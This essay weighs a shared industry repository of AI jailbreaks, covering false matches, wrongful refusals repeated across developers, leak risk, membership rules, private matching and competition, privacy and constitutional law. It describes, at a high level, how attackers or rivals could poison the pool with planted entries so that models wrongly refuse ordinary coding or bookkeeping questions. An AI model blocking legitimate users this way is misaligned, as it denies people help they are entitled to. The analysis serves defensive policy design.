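The developer shouldn't judge intent by the user's explanation alone. Isak and Dressman point out that anyone can claim to be a student working on a class project. A novelist can also sound much more violent than an actual murderer. The user's actions are better evidence, such as naming a real target, persisting after several refusals or collecting the parts of a weapon one by one.

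### What a match should set off

A developer can respond to a shared entry in four ways, and a mistake does more harm with each successive one. The table uses the 10,000 false matches from the illustrative example.

| Response | What false matches would do | When it is reasonable |
|---|---|---|
| Use the entry only for training and testing | No user is matched directly, but a bad entry may distort a classifier | The entry meets the inclusion rule |
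| Send the match for review | Staff or software examine 10,000 harmless conversations | The technique is severe enough to justify the intrusion |
| Refuse the request | 10,000 people don't get an answer | The danger is high and a second check agrees |
| Restrict the account | 10,000 people lose some or all access | A person has read the conversation and found strong evidence of intent |

The Frontier Model Forum's agreement already requires members to use shared information only for safety or security. They may use it, for example, to test models, fill gaps in safety training, improve safeguards and monitoring, and build profiles of likely attackers. The list of permitted uses doesn't specify what evidence a developer needs before acting against an individual user.

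Even training can spread a mistake. Peng and colleagues turned one example of each type of jailbreak into as many as 1,000 variants to train their classifier. If one of those examples had been a harmless question mislabeled as a jailbreak, the classifier could have been trained on as many as 1,000 mislabeled variants. Testing is safer because staff can look at a surprising result before they change anything.

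Review can sometimes be automated. In one system that Cunningham and colleagues describe, a first check that uses little compute sends about 10% of traffic to a more accurate classifier. Their final system also works in two stages and would refuse only 0.05% of traffic. At those rates, 100 million conversations would lead to 10 million second checks and 50,000 refusals. If only 1,000 of the conversations were real misuse, at least 98% of those refusals would be wrong, but refusing everything the first check flagged would block 10 million conversations.

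The second check works best when it has information the first one lacked. Anthropic's nuclear classifier flagged conversations one at a time, and another system then summarised related flags together. With that extra context, the second system correctly classified the conversations about the Middle East as news discussions. When part of a user's conversation matches a shared entry, the developer should likewise look at the rest of that conversation.

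Restricting an account needs the most evidence because the user loses much more than one answer. A match alone should never be enough, since automatic suspension in the illustrative example would punish about twelve innocent people for every real offender.

### The same wrong refusal from every developer

At present, someone who gets a wrong refusal from one chatbot can try another. Suppose a hospital pharmacist asks which doses of a drug are lethal so that she can set the alarms on an infusion pump. Developer A mistakes her question for a plan to poison someone and adds it to the pool. If every member trains on the entry, she may get the same refusal from all their chatbots, and no developer will see its own refusal as odd because the others refuse too.

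If five developers each wrongly refused 1% of harmless questions about drugs, and their mistakes were independent, all five would refuse the same question only once in 10 billion. If they all used one classifier with the same threshold, they would all refuse one question in 100. Developers' mistakes already overlap, because they train on similar data and worry about the same subjects, so the real increase in questions refused by everyone would be much smaller. It would still mostly affect people with unusual but legitimate needs, who have the most reason to try a second chatbot.

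Supporters of pooling can reply that each developer keeps its own policies. In BinaryShield's design, each service decides how to handle a match and reports back only the number of matches. GIFCT says much the same about its database. One AI developer might refuse the pharmacist's question on a homework app for children, while another might allow it for verified hospitals.

That reply is convincing only if developers make separate decisions. A small company may copy every entry into its filter because it has nobody to check them. A large one may worry about being sued if it ignores an entry and someone later gets hurt. Both have a reason to refuse whenever another developer has refused.

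The choice of what to share can make it easier for each developer to decide for itself. A shared classifier contains A's judgement about pharmacists, which B may not notice. A written description, with examples of harmless requests that look similar, lets B see where A drew the line and draw a different one. The operator could also send the same harmless questions to every member's model before and after adding an entry. If the number of questions that all the models refused went up, the entry would probably be too broad.

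## Deciding who may join and guarding the store

A repository of jailbreaks protects more models as more developers join, but every new member is another place it can leak from. Suppose each member has a 2% chance of leaking the repository in any year, independently of the others. With *n* members, the chance of at least one leak is:

1 − 0.98ⁿ

That gives 11% for a group of six, 55% for one the size of GIFCT (39 members at the end of 2025), and 91% for one the size of NVIDIA's Open Secure AI Alliance (120 organisations). The 2% is invented, and the number of people who can open the files probably matters more than the number of companies. Still, a large group would need much better security than a small one to run the same risk.

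A small group leaves out developers whose models attackers can use instead. In June, the Frontier Model Forum's executive director listed its six member firms as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (Meserole, 2026). SpaceXAI was not among them, and a month later its Grok 4.5 was the cheapest model to jailbreak in FAR.AI's tests. But the developers that most need the database's entries may also be the worst at keeping them secure.

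### Entry rules at GIFCT and the Frontier Model Forum

GIFCT is open to any technology platform that meets six conditions. According to GIFCT, an applicant must:

- publicly prohibit terrorist or violent extremist activity
- be able to handle users' reports and appeals
- want to explore new technical solutions
- regularly publish transparency data
- commit publicly to respecting human rights
- support civil society groups that challenge extremism

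None of these concerns how well the applicant protects data. That omission is acceptable for GIFCT because its database holds hashes instead of videos. Penalties for misusing the database range from a temporary ban to expulsion (GIFCT, 2022), and GIFCT can seek damages from a company that breaks its information-sharing agreement.

The membership conditions may have improved some applicants' behaviour. During 2024, four platforms working towards membership published their first transparency reports, four made public commitments to human rights and two strengthened their policies on terrorism. An AI repository could likewise require applicants to give outsiders a specific way to report jailbreaks, which Google and Meta both lacked in August 2026.

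The Frontier Model Forum is more selective. According to its *Membership* page, a company needs the ability to develop or deploy frontier models at scale, a track record on safety and a willingness to contribute. *Our mission* defines a frontier model as one that outperforms all others that have been widely available for at least 12 months. The best open models trailed the best closed ones by an average of about four months in 2026, so their developers would probably meet the first condition. The other two conditions give the Forum more room to turn a company away.

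Lantern gives its current participants a say in who joins. According to BSR, the Tech Coalition checks that an applicant is eligible and shows the application to current participants before approving it. Participants may know that an applicant is careless with data, but some may also compete with it, which could raise problems under competition law.

### Applicants that need different access

Start-ups could join gradually. According to its application form, GIFCT doesn't require a company to meet every condition at the outset, and it offers mentoring. TikTok took part in GIFCT's working groups before becoming a member (TikTok, 2025). But many AI start-ups have little need for a repository of jailbreaks. A homework app built on Claude, for example, relies largely on Anthropic's safeguards. A five-person company that trains its own model has more need, if the model is capable enough to help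 with serious misuse. The repository's operator could give that company a finished classifier, so that the company never has to store the jailbreaks.

Open-weight developers can't fix copies of a model that people have already downloaded, so the best time to give them access to the pooled database is during the final months of training and testing. Open and closed developers are partly organising in separate groups. Cawley (2026) reported in *Nvidia launches Open Secure AI Alliance* that NVIDIA's alliance launched without OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

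Chinese developers make several of the best open models, so an attacker whom American companies have blocked has good reason to try them. Improving those models' safeguards would be useful, but full membership for their developers seems unlikely. The Forum's members already exchange information to stop Chinese competitors from copying their models. Roya News' *Rare alliance between major U.S. artificial intelligence companies* reports that OpenAI accused DeepSeek, in a memo to Congress, of trying to "free-ride" on American labs' work.

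The operator could still send one-way warnings to non-members. For example, it could tell Moonshot, the Chinese company behind Kimi, about a jailbreak that works on Kimi but not on any member's model. Moonshot could then improve its next version without seeing anything that endangered the members. But the operator would have to withhold jailbreaks that also worked on a member's model, and those are probably the ones most worth fixing.

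Academic researchers get no access to GIFCT's database. GIFCT's *FAQs* directs them to GNET, the research network it funds. If an AI repository also denied them access, they still could not measure how much developers' records overlap or how often jailbreaks transfer. The operator could run those calculations for them and return the totals, so that they would not need to read any jailbreaks.

Safety testers such as FAR.AI already have working jailbreaks, so allowing them to submit entries adds little risk. They don't need to read anyone else's entries, but they do need to know whether each developer received their report and fixed the flaw, so that they can tell when to retest the model or warn someone else.

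### Why developers hold back

A developer that shares a jailbreak reveals a weakness in its product and may create evidence for a future lawsuit. It also saves its competitors from having to find the flaw themselves.

Suppose six developers each have one jailbreak to share. A developer that shares loses 3 units, and each of the other five gains 2. Each developer's net gain depends on its own choice and the others' choices.

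| | The other five share | The other five don't |
|---|---|---|
| It shares | 10 − 3 = 7 | −3 |
| It doesn't share | 10 | 0 |

Whatever the others do, the developer gains 3 units by keeping its jailbreak to itself. If all six do this, each ends up with nothing instead of 7 units. *Information Sharing as a Critical Best Practice*, a chapter on international cybersecurity, connects information sharing with the work of Elinor Ostrom, a political economist who studied such collective-action problems.

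Under a rule that only contributors get access, a developer that shares nothing gets 0 instead of 10, so it does better by sharing, as long as the others do too.

### Rules that cybersecurity groups have tried

The clearest example of access in return for data comes from VirusTotal, a Google-owned service that checks suspicious files with dozens of companies' antivirus programs. Some newer security companies were using the results without adding a scanner. In May 2016, VirusTotal began requiring companies to contribute a scanner if they wanted the others' results. CrowdStrike, a newer company that had not been contributing one, added its scanner that August.

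The timing suggests that the rule helped, but its effect depended on how much the companies wanted the data. An AI repository would have less leverage over Anthropic and OpenAI. FAR.AI's July tests found no universal jailbreak for their models, so the two companies may have the least to gain from other developers' entries.

Requiring a minimum contribution can encourage companies to send large amounts of low-value material. The Cyber Threat Alliance, which security companies founded in 2014, initially required members to supply 1,000 new malware samples a day. It later adopted a points system that rewards useful context as well as volume.

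A numerical quota would suit jailbreaks even less. In Gray Swan's tests, attempts succeeded far more often on NVIDIA's model than on OpenAI's, so a quota that was easy for NVIDIA might force OpenAI to pad its contribution. A better rule would require members to report every jailbreak above a certain severity within a fixed time. The rating system Ferreira describes could supply the threshold, though an auditor would have to look for unreported jailbreaks.

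Anonymous submission protects a contributor's reputation. FS-ISAC, which shares information about cyberattacks among financial companies, lets its members submit reports anonymously. But it's easier to remain anonymous among thousands of banks than among six AI developers. A report about an unreleased version of GPT would almost certainly have come from OpenAI, and removing the model's name would make the report less useful. The operator could hide the contributor's name from other members but keep it on file in case the report turned out to be false.

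Companies also want protection from the legal consequences of sharing. In an issue brief, the Frontier Model Forum argues that uncertainty about what the law allows can undermine sharing. FS-ISAC's *Operating Rules* keep regulators out of its channels, so a bank can warn its peers without automatically informing its regulator.

Legal protection doesn't guarantee that companies will share. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects American companies from lawsuits when they share threat data in approved ways. But the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security reported in 2024 that the amount of data shared through the government's automated service had fallen by 93% in two years, partly because one large contributor, a federal agency, had stopped using it.

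### How experts ranked information sharing

Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, propose a dedicated sharing organisation for AI, with membership fees, contribution requirements, legal protections and different levels of access. They say that similar organisations have proved effective in finance, energy and healthcare, but give no measurements of the results.

Information and incident sharing ranks second for importance and sixth for cost-effectiveness in their agenda. That entry combines three proposals that the experts had scored separately.

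| Proposal | Importance | Cost-effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Governments share intelligence about threats with AI developers | 46.75 (second) | 0.14 |
| A new organisation shares information across industry and government | 37.89 (seventh) | 0.08 |
| Experts recommend procedures for sharing AI security incidents | 32.50 | 0.59 (seventh) |

Government intelligence therefore ranks second for importance. The cost-effectiveness ranking is for the proposal on incident procedures, which moved from seventh to sixth when the researchers left out a higher-ranked item already on their importance list. A misuse repository is most like the new organisation, which scored well for importance but poorly for cost-effectiveness. A low cost-effectiveness score can mean that a project would take a lot of effort, that many similar projects already exist, or both.

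The researchers began with five interviews and a list of 60 possible projects. At a workshop, 14 experts added ideas and rated each project's importance from 1 to 5. Seven came from industry, four from government and three from civil society. Seven other experts then estimated the effort each project would take, and the researchers counted existing efforts of the same kind. They calculated cost-effectiveness as:

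average importance ÷ (average effort × (existing efforts + 1))

Before averaging the importance ratings, the researchers converted the five possible scores to −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, so a 5 counted ten times as much as a 4. If all 14 experts rated a project, one expert changing a 4 to a 5 would raise its average by 6.4 points. Only nine points separated the first project from the seventh, so two such changes could have moved the sharing organisation to the top. The researchers recruited the experts largely through professional networks, and acknowledge that the group may not represent the whole field.

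### What a thief would gain

Someone who stole GIFCT's hashes couldn't use them to watch the videos, but a stolen jailbreak may work immediately. The thief would avoid the cost of finding one, which FAR.AI put at over $14,000 for the best-defended models, and could sell many copies before developers blocked it.

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, released in October 2026, faced a small version of this problem. It tested 12 attacks on eight open-weight systems and divided the resulting material as follows.

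| Published | Kept for authorised auditors and researchers |
|---|---|
| Broad categories of attack | The specific attacks, prompts, templates and code |
| Each system's overall grade | Each system's results by type of harm or attack |
| Scoring rules and the automated judges' error rates | The judges' prompts, settings and decision thresholds |

MLCommons treated every decision to publish as irreversible and considered the worst realistic harm rather than the typical one. For weapons capable of mass harm, it expects to publish only results pooled across all systems. It was equally cautious about child sexual exploitation, but child-safety experts said results for each system would help organisations that respond to abuse. MLCommons expects to publish those results once it can give reliable margins of error.

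The secrecy also has a scientific purpose. If developers had the exact prompts, they could train their models to refuse them and score better without making the models much safer. But outsiders have to trust whoever inspects the hidden material. So far, one of MLCommons' own member organisations has reviewed how the attacks work, which is useful but less convincing than an independent review.

A repository could also borrow a method from MLCommons' general safety benchmark, which divides more than 24,000 prompts in each language between a public practice set and a private test set. The repository's operator could give members some invented examples of a new technique and keep others hidden. If a member's updated classifier blocked only the examples the member had received, the operator would know that the classifier had learned the wording and not the technique.

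### Levels of access and delayed release

Some security groups already reserve sensitive information for members they have checked more thoroughly. TF-CSIRT, a European network of teams that respond to computer security incidents, lists new teams publicly, but only accredited teams can vote and see restricted information. A jailbreak repository could also set different access rules for different entries.

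| What the operator releases | Who receives it |
|---|---|
| A warning with the type of harm and its severity | All members |
| A description with invented examples | Affected developers immediately, and other vetted members after a fix |
| The working jailbreak | Named staff at affected developers, and auditors |

The operator would have to test every serious jailbreak on every member's models to find out which developers were affected. Unaffected companies would then not have to guard that jailbreak. But the operator would become the most attractive target for attackers, because it would hold all the jailbreaks and a list of the models they worked on.

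Waiting for a fix is harder with several developers than with one. Suppose developer A blocks a jailbreak on 3 March and developer B blocks it on 20 March, but developer C says it has no plans to fix it. If the operator waits for C, nobody else gets the description. If the operator releases the description on 21 March, C's model is still vulnerable and more people know how to exploit it. A 90-day deadline would put pressure on C and limit how long everyone else waits. For a jailbreak that helps people make chemical weapons, the operator might reasonably keep the working prompts secret even after the deadline.

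### Checking a prompt without seeing the entry

A developer can check for a match without downloading the repository or revealing its user's prompt. One method, called private set intersection, lets two organisations find the items they share without revealing the rest. In a simplified example, a user's prompt is identical to an entry in the repository, so both have the same hash, 4. The developer's secret number is 3 and the operator's is 5. Each side raises the numbers it handles to the power of its secret number, divides the result by 23 and keeps the remainder.

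1. The developer calculates 4³ = 64, which leaves 18, and sends 18 to the operator.
2. The operator calculates 18⁵, which leaves 3, and sends back 3.
3. The operator disguises its own entry by calculating 4⁵ = 1,024, which leaves 12, and sends 12.
4. The developer calculates 12³ = 1,728, which also leaves 3, so the prompt matches the entry.

The results match because both sides raised 4 to the power of 3 × 5, in a different order. A prompt with the hash 9 would have produced 6 instead. Real systems use far larger numbers, so that neither side can work backwards to the other's hashes.

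This version finds only exact matches, so a user can defeat it by changing one word. Researchers have developed versions that find approximate matches, but these take more computing and would still depend on a good fingerprint of the prompt's meaning. A dishonest employee could also keep rewording a jailbreak until it no longer matched. The operator would need to limit each member's queries and investigate sudden increases.

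### Planted entries

Anyone who can add entries can try to poison the repository. A member that sells a coding assistant could, for example, label 50 ordinary questions about login pages as hacking attempts. If competitors train their classifiers on those entries, their models may start refusing routine programming work, and some of their customers may switch to that member's product.

An outsider could corrupt the pool without joining it by repeatedly sending a developer a well-known jailbreak that mentions a particular brand of accounting software. If the developer added these prompts to the pool, a classifier might learn to treat the brand name as a warning sign and block questions from ordinary bookkeepers.

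Antivirus companies have dealt with a similar problem. Joseph Menn reported for Reuters in 2015 on an experiment in which Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company, created ten harmless files and told VirusTotal that they were malicious. Within a week and a half, as many as 14 other companies were flagging the files too. Kaspersky presented the results openly in 2010 as evidence that competitors were copying its work.

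Two former employees told Reuters that Kaspersky had also secretly sabotaged competitors. They said its engineers added malicious code to copies of common software and submitted them anonymously, hoping other companies' products would flag the genuine software too. Kaspersky denied this. Executives at Microsoft, AVG and Avast confirmed that someone had tried to cause false positives in their products, and AVG's former technology chief said the bad samples stopped after the company added filters and improved its detection.

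In the Kaspersky experiment, agreement among 15 companies was no stronger evidence than one company's judgment, because 14 of them hadn't examined the files properly. Members of an AI repository should therefore judge a sample of entries before they can see the contributor's label. GIFCT's members rarely volunteer feedback on one another's hashes, so the repository's operator would do better to assign these checks than to rely on volunteers.

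Developers can also test new entries before using them. They could train a trial version of the classifier with the entries included and run it on a fixed set of ordinary requests, including questions about login pages and accounting software. If it blocked many more of them than the old version, they could remove one contributor's entries at a time to find the cause. A cap on each contributor's share of the training data would limit the damage from planted entries that passed the test.

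## Competition law, privacy and government access

Competition law limits what rivals may tell each other about their products, and privacy law limits what they may pass on about their customers. In the United States, constitutional limits on searches can also apply to a repository whose operator works too closely with the government.

### What rivals may tell each other

The Sherman Act, the main American competition statute, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts automatically condemn a few kinds of agreement, such as price-fixing. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", which weighs an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits to competition. Article 101 of the EU's founding treaty contains a similar prohibition but exempts agreements that bring real improvements, give consumers a fair share of the benefits, impose no unnecessary restrictions and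 leave enough competition in the market.

Under either system, developers can probably exchange most jailbreaks lawfully, because a competitor learns little about prices or business plans from a jailbreak. It may learn more from the details attached. Suppose developer A reports a jailbreak in an unreleased model and mentions that fixing it will delay the launch from March to May. Developer B, which had planned to cut its prices in March, decides to wait. B needed the jailbreak to protect its own model, but it had no safety reason to know the launch date.

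| What members exchange or agree | Competition risk | Safer alternative |
|---|---|---|
| How a jailbreak works and how to block it | Low | None needed |
| A flaw in an unreleased model | Moderate, as it may reveal launch plans | The operator passes on the technique without the model's name or dates |
| What each member spends on reviewing conversations | High, as it reveals costs | Leave it out |
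| A promise that every member will refuse a named customer | High, as it is a joint boycott | Each member sees the evidence and decides alone |
| A promise to release nothing until everyone has fixed a flaw | High, as it restricts output | Each member sets its own release date |

An agreement that restricts competition can be unlawful even if it is well intended. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had barred its members from discussing fees until a client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that competing on price would lead to cheap, dangerous buildings. The court refused to consider whether competition itself was bad for safety. AI developers would have the same difficulty defending an agreement to stop competing on release dates.

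Keeping a competitor out of the repository could also break competition law. In 1985 the Supreme Court declined to treat an office-supply cooperative's expulsion of a member shop as automatically illegal, because nobody had shown that the cooperative had market power or controlled something shops needed to compete. A developer without access to the repository can still find jailbreaks itself, so it would probably have a weak case today. Its case would be stronger if large customers started buying only from members. The operator could reduce the risk by publishing its entry conditions and deciding on applications itself, instead of giving competitors a veto.

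### The missing American guidance

In December 2024, the US Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew their 2000 guidelines on working with competitors. The guidelines had included "safety zones", according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). The main one covered collaborations with no more than 20% of a market, so the leading AI developers would probably have been too big to use it. Their main loss is an official account of how the agencies would analyse their plans.

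In February 2026 the agencies asked the public what new guidance should cover, and the FTC listed information and data sharing as a possible topic. They were still working on the guidance in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors have a chapter on exchanging information. They treat exchanges of future prices or output as especially serious, and suggest using an independent trustee or a "clean team" to keep sensitive data from the staff who set prices.

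Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* argues that the American gap is doing damage. It cites testimony by Chris Meserole, the Frontier Model Forum's executive director, that members had been cautious about even discussing how to identify distillation attacks and, because of competition law, had not discussed how to counter them at all. This is consistent with Bloomberg's report in April that three developers were sharing information to detect such attacks, since they could do so without agreeing on a joint response.

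The evidence that competition law deters sharing comes largely from companies and their lawyers, who would benefit from an exemption. The article comes from the Law Reform Institute, which also has a stake because it drafted its own legislative proposal. Miller, a lawyer at the firm V&E, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, however, that existing law leaves developers more room to cooperate on safety than the debate suggests. The Forum's members did agree to exchange jailbreaks, though it took about a year of work.

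The agencies could remove much of the doubt by issuing a joint statement. In 2014, when companies were nervous about exchanging data on cyberattacks, the agencies declared that competition law was not "a roadblock to legitimate cybersecurity information sharing". They reasoned that such data is usually technical and very different from prices or business plans. The same is true of most jailbreaks. But Just Security points out that such a statement doesn't bind private plaintiffs or stop claims under state law.

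A repository's operator could also ask the Department of Justice for a business review letter, which states whether the department intends to challenge a proposed arrangement. Just Security objects that these letters often take months. That is too slow for researchers who need to share a newly found, dangerous jailbreak, but an operator would need a letter for its standing rules only once.

### Sharing data or slowing down together

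In September 2026, the debate over competition law shifted mostly to slowing AI development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for an exemption that would let rivals coordinate a slower pace. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, responded that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that wanted both new regulations and an exemption, though he said this was his personal opinion (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the request "a ruse".

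The following month, the administration called the companies' bid "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. In other words, officials suspected the companies of using safety to protect themselves from new competitors.

A repository of jailbreaks has more support, including from people who are wary of large developers. Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm that backs many start-ups, asks in its *a16z Response to the FTC DOJ Request for Comment* (2026) for a safe harbour that expressly covers "AI misuse information sharing". The firm also wants exchanges of plans for prices, output and innovation to "remain highly suspect". The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a think tank that generally favours less regulation, asks for a safe harbour covering AI safety and cybersecurity.

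Most of the competition experts consulted for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) opposed a formal exemption but saw value in guidance. One warned of "a long history" of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. They were asked about coordinated slowdowns, so their answers are only indirect evidence of their views on sharing jailbreaks. Developers that want a repository would do well to keep it separate from any proposal to delay releases.

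### The 2015 cybersecurity law and the AI bill

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from lawsuits over the threat data they share and exempts these exchanges from competition law. It also shields what companies send the government from public disclosure requests and restricts how regulators may use it. Before sharing an indicator of an attack, a company must remove personal information that it knows is not directly related to the threat.

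The Act would be a weak legal basis for an AI repository. It covers methods of defeating the controls that protect a computer system and the information on it. That might include a prompt that makes an AI agent hand over another customer's files, but probably not one that gets a chatbot to explain how to culture a dangerous bacterium, because the computer and its data are unharmed.

The Act's protections also keep expiring. They lapsed on 30 September 2025 (Mayer Brown, *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Lapses*, 2025). Congress restored them until January 2026 and then extended them to the end of September (Inside Privacy, *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through September 2026*). Another stopgap runs out on 11 December 2026. Banks, utilities and other industries want an extension through 2035 (DiMolfetta, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber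 threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, 2026). Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible Senate committee, insists that any long-term renewal include a provision on speech (Roll Call, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026).

In July 2026, Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced an AI bill, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), which has not become law. It would exempt companies from competition law when they exchange information in good faith about any of six kinds of risk, including help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, offensive cyber weapons, and theft of models by hostile states.

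The exemption has several limits that would matter to a repository:

- A company that relies on it must prove that it probably acted in good faith and almost entirely for security.
- A company that receives information must use it for security and have controls against other uses.
- Boycotts, price-fixing and exchanges of price or cost information remain illegal.
- The government can ask a court to stop an exchange that is likely to increase the risks overall, even if the companies meant well.

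The last of these could apply to a repository that kept leaking working jailbreaks. The requirement to prove good faith is a reason to record why members shared each entry and what they did with it.

The list of risks would also give members a legal reason to keep the repository's scope narrow. If they began with jailbreaks for questions about biological weapons and later added prompts for writing romance scams, the additions would probably fall outside the exemption. Exchanging them might well still be lawful, but members would again have to rely on their lawyers' judgement.

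The bill also permits agreements to delay a model, provided the companies notify the Department of Justice beforehand. Such agreements are much more contentious than exchanging jailbreaks, and permitting them may make the bill harder to pass. The bill deals only with competition law, so a user could still bring claims against a member that had shared their private conversation.

### When a prompt contains personal data

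The Frontier Model Forum's *Privacy Notice* says members' exchanges may occasionally include personal data. Most of what they share is technical, but some may contain online identifiers, timestamps or information about users' prompts and the model's answers.

Suppose a woman in Lyon tells a chatbot that she has epilepsy and names her doctor. She then pastes in a jailbreak from a forum to ask how to make her own medicine. The developer wants to add the jailbreak to a shared database. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) would affect the entry in four ways.

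| Requirement | What it means for this entry |
|---|---|
| Legal basis | The developer needs a ground recognised by the GDPR for sharing her data |
| Data minimisation | It should share only what other developers need, which excludes her doctor's name and her illness |
| Limited retention | The operator should delete anything about her once it no longer needs it |
| Users' rights | She can ask for a copy, a correction or deletion, and can object to the use of her data |

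The Forum says it may rely on "legitimate interest" as its legal basis. An organisation using this ground must have a genuine purpose, need the data to achieve it and show that the person's rights don't outweigh that purpose. Preventing serious misuse is clearly a genuine purpose. The need for the data is harder to show, because describing the jailbreak with some invented examples would usually protect other developers just as well as sharing the user's actual words.

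Sharing the raw prompt is even harder to justify because it reveals her epilepsy. The GDPR gives health data extra protection, and a legitimate interest is not enough by itself to share it. The developer would also need one of a short list of further grounds, such as explicit consent. Removing the medical details would be much easier.

The Forum sets no fixed retention period and keeps personal data for "as long as necessary", depending on the type of data and other factors. A repository could set more specific rules, such as deleting the original prompt once the affected developers have fixed the flaw and keeping the invented examples for as long as they are useful in testing.

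Users will find it hard to exercise their rights over their data if they don't know it has been shared. The GDPR generally requires an organisation that obtains personal data from someone else to inform the person it concerns within a month, unless this would take disproportionate effort or seriously undermine the purpose of processing the data. An operator could plausibly use the second exception during an investigation, but it would be harder to justify never telling someone who had only copied a prompt from a forum.

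Deleting the entry also wouldn't undo its influence on classifiers that members had already trained, which is another reason to remove her details before sharing anything.

### Account identifiers

If the developer also shared her email address, other developers could recognise her and might close her accounts because of something she typed elsewhere.

Hashing the address wouldn't solve the problem. In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice held that data stripped of names may be personal for one organisation and not for another, depending on whether the organisation holding it can reasonably identify the person. A developer can hash all its customers' addresses and look for a match. The hash is shared so that members can find her, so it remains personal data for any member that has her as a customer.

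An entry that accuses a user of planning a crime could fall under the GDPR's stricter rules for data about criminal convictions and offences, which organisations may process only under official control or where a law authorises it. The GDPR also restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect someone. In a 2023 case about credit scores, the Court of Justice held that a company can make such a decision by producing a score, if others rely heavily on that score. A database operator that assigned danger scores to users might therefore be responsible for the bans that followed, even though each member technically made its own choice.

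The United States has no equivalent general privacy law, but the Stored Communications Act of 1986 limits what communications services may disclose. A covered service needs a specific exception to give anyone the contents of a customer's messages. It may give other companies the customer's account records, but usually can't volunteer them to a government body. How far the Act covers chatbots is unsettled. If it does cover them, developers could share usernames through a private repository, but usually could not volunteer them to one run by the government.

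### How courts have treated NCMEC

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution restricts searches by the government but not by private companies. If a company searches a customer's files on its own initiative, police may repeat that search without a warrant, but they generally need one to look further. American courts have spent a decade deciding how this rule applies to hash matches.

A federal appeals court ruled in *United States v. Ackerman* (2016) that NCMEC, though a private non-profit, counted as part of the government for this purpose, because Congress had given it duties and powers that ordinary charities don't have. For example, companies must report apparent child abuse images to it, and it may lawfully receive images that are illegal for anyone else to possess. Neil Gorsuch, now a Supreme Court justice, wrote the opinion.

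Appeals courts have disagreed about what officials may do after a match. Each court's rulings bind only the federal courts in its own region.

| Case | What the company's software matched | What officials opened without a warrant | Ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Ackerman* (Tenth Circuit, 2016) | One of four images attached to an email | NCMEC opened the email and all four images | This went beyond the company's search |
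| *Reddick* (Fifth Circuit, 2018) | Files in online storage | Police opened the matched files | Lawful |
| *Miller* (Sixth Circuit, 2020) | Two files | A detective opened both | Lawful |
| *Wilson* (Ninth Circuit, 2021) | Four images | An investigator opened all four | Unlawful |
| *Maher* (Second Circuit, 2024) | One image | Police opened it | Unlawful, but the court allowed the evidence because police had acted in good faith |

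In *Miller*, the judges thought a hash match made it virtually certain that the files were ones Google's staff had already seen. The detective learned nothing important by opening them. In *Wilson*, the judges emphasised that nobody at Google had looked at Wilson's own files. Google had reported only a general category, so the investigator learned a lot more by viewing the images.

A match between AI prompts would usually give police less to rely on than the match in *Miller*, because software that looks for paraphrases can't provide anything close to virtual certainty. Police would probably need a warrant to read a conversation that only software has flagged, even where courts follow *Miller*. They have a better argument for reading, without a warrant, any part that an employee has already read. A developer that refers a user to the police should therefore record exactly what its staff read.

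### If a state requires, runs or receives the repository

An occasional report from a developer to the government changes little legally, because the developer searched its own service for its own reasons and courts treat that as a private search.

In the United States, a law requiring developers to search users' conversations could lead courts to treat those searches as the government's own. In 1989 the Supreme Court treated drug tests by private railway companies as government searches, partly because federal rules required some of the tests and strongly encouraged others. American law avoids this problem with child abuse images. Companies must report the images they know about, but the law states that they need not look for any. If a law made AI developers search every conversation and add the results to a repository, defendants could argue that the searches were unconstitutional. The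 government might then lose evidence that it could have used if the searches had been voluntary.

Such a mandate could also conflict with EU law. In 2014 the Court of Justice struck down a directive that made telecoms companies keep records of nearly everyone's communications for possible use by police. A law that required developers to hand over suspicious prompts in bulk would invite the same challenge, but a law that required them to report severe jailbreaks, without any information about users, would be much easier to defend.

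If the state ran the repository, an American court could treat it the way the court in *Ackerman* treated NCMEC. This matters for the proposed AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC), which the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for the Department of Homeland Security to lead. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) also recommends that the department establish an AI-ISAC, so that frontier developers and national security agencies can share threat intelligence. The paper is mainly concerned with spies or insiders tampering with a model, for example by planting text in its training data that makes it write insecure code.

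Most of that information would concern attackers and models, so agencies and developers could exchange it without exposing ordinary users. Agencies could warn developers about a foreign group's methods, and developers could describe the tampered data they had found. A centre that also collected users' prompts would need much stricter rules. It would be simplest to leave the prompts with a private operator and send the government only descriptions of techniques. The Frontier Model Forum is already exploring what it could appropriately share with governments.

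Governments can pressure even a private database operator. *Hash Databases, Due Diligence, and the Boundaries of Government Oversight* (2025), from the Global Network Initiative, a group of companies, human rights organisations and others that works to protect free expression and privacy, summarises a discussion of this problem. Speakers warned that governments were taking more interest in shared databases, through both regulation and direct requests for access, and feared that vague legal definitions could turn a safety tool into one for censorship or surveillance.

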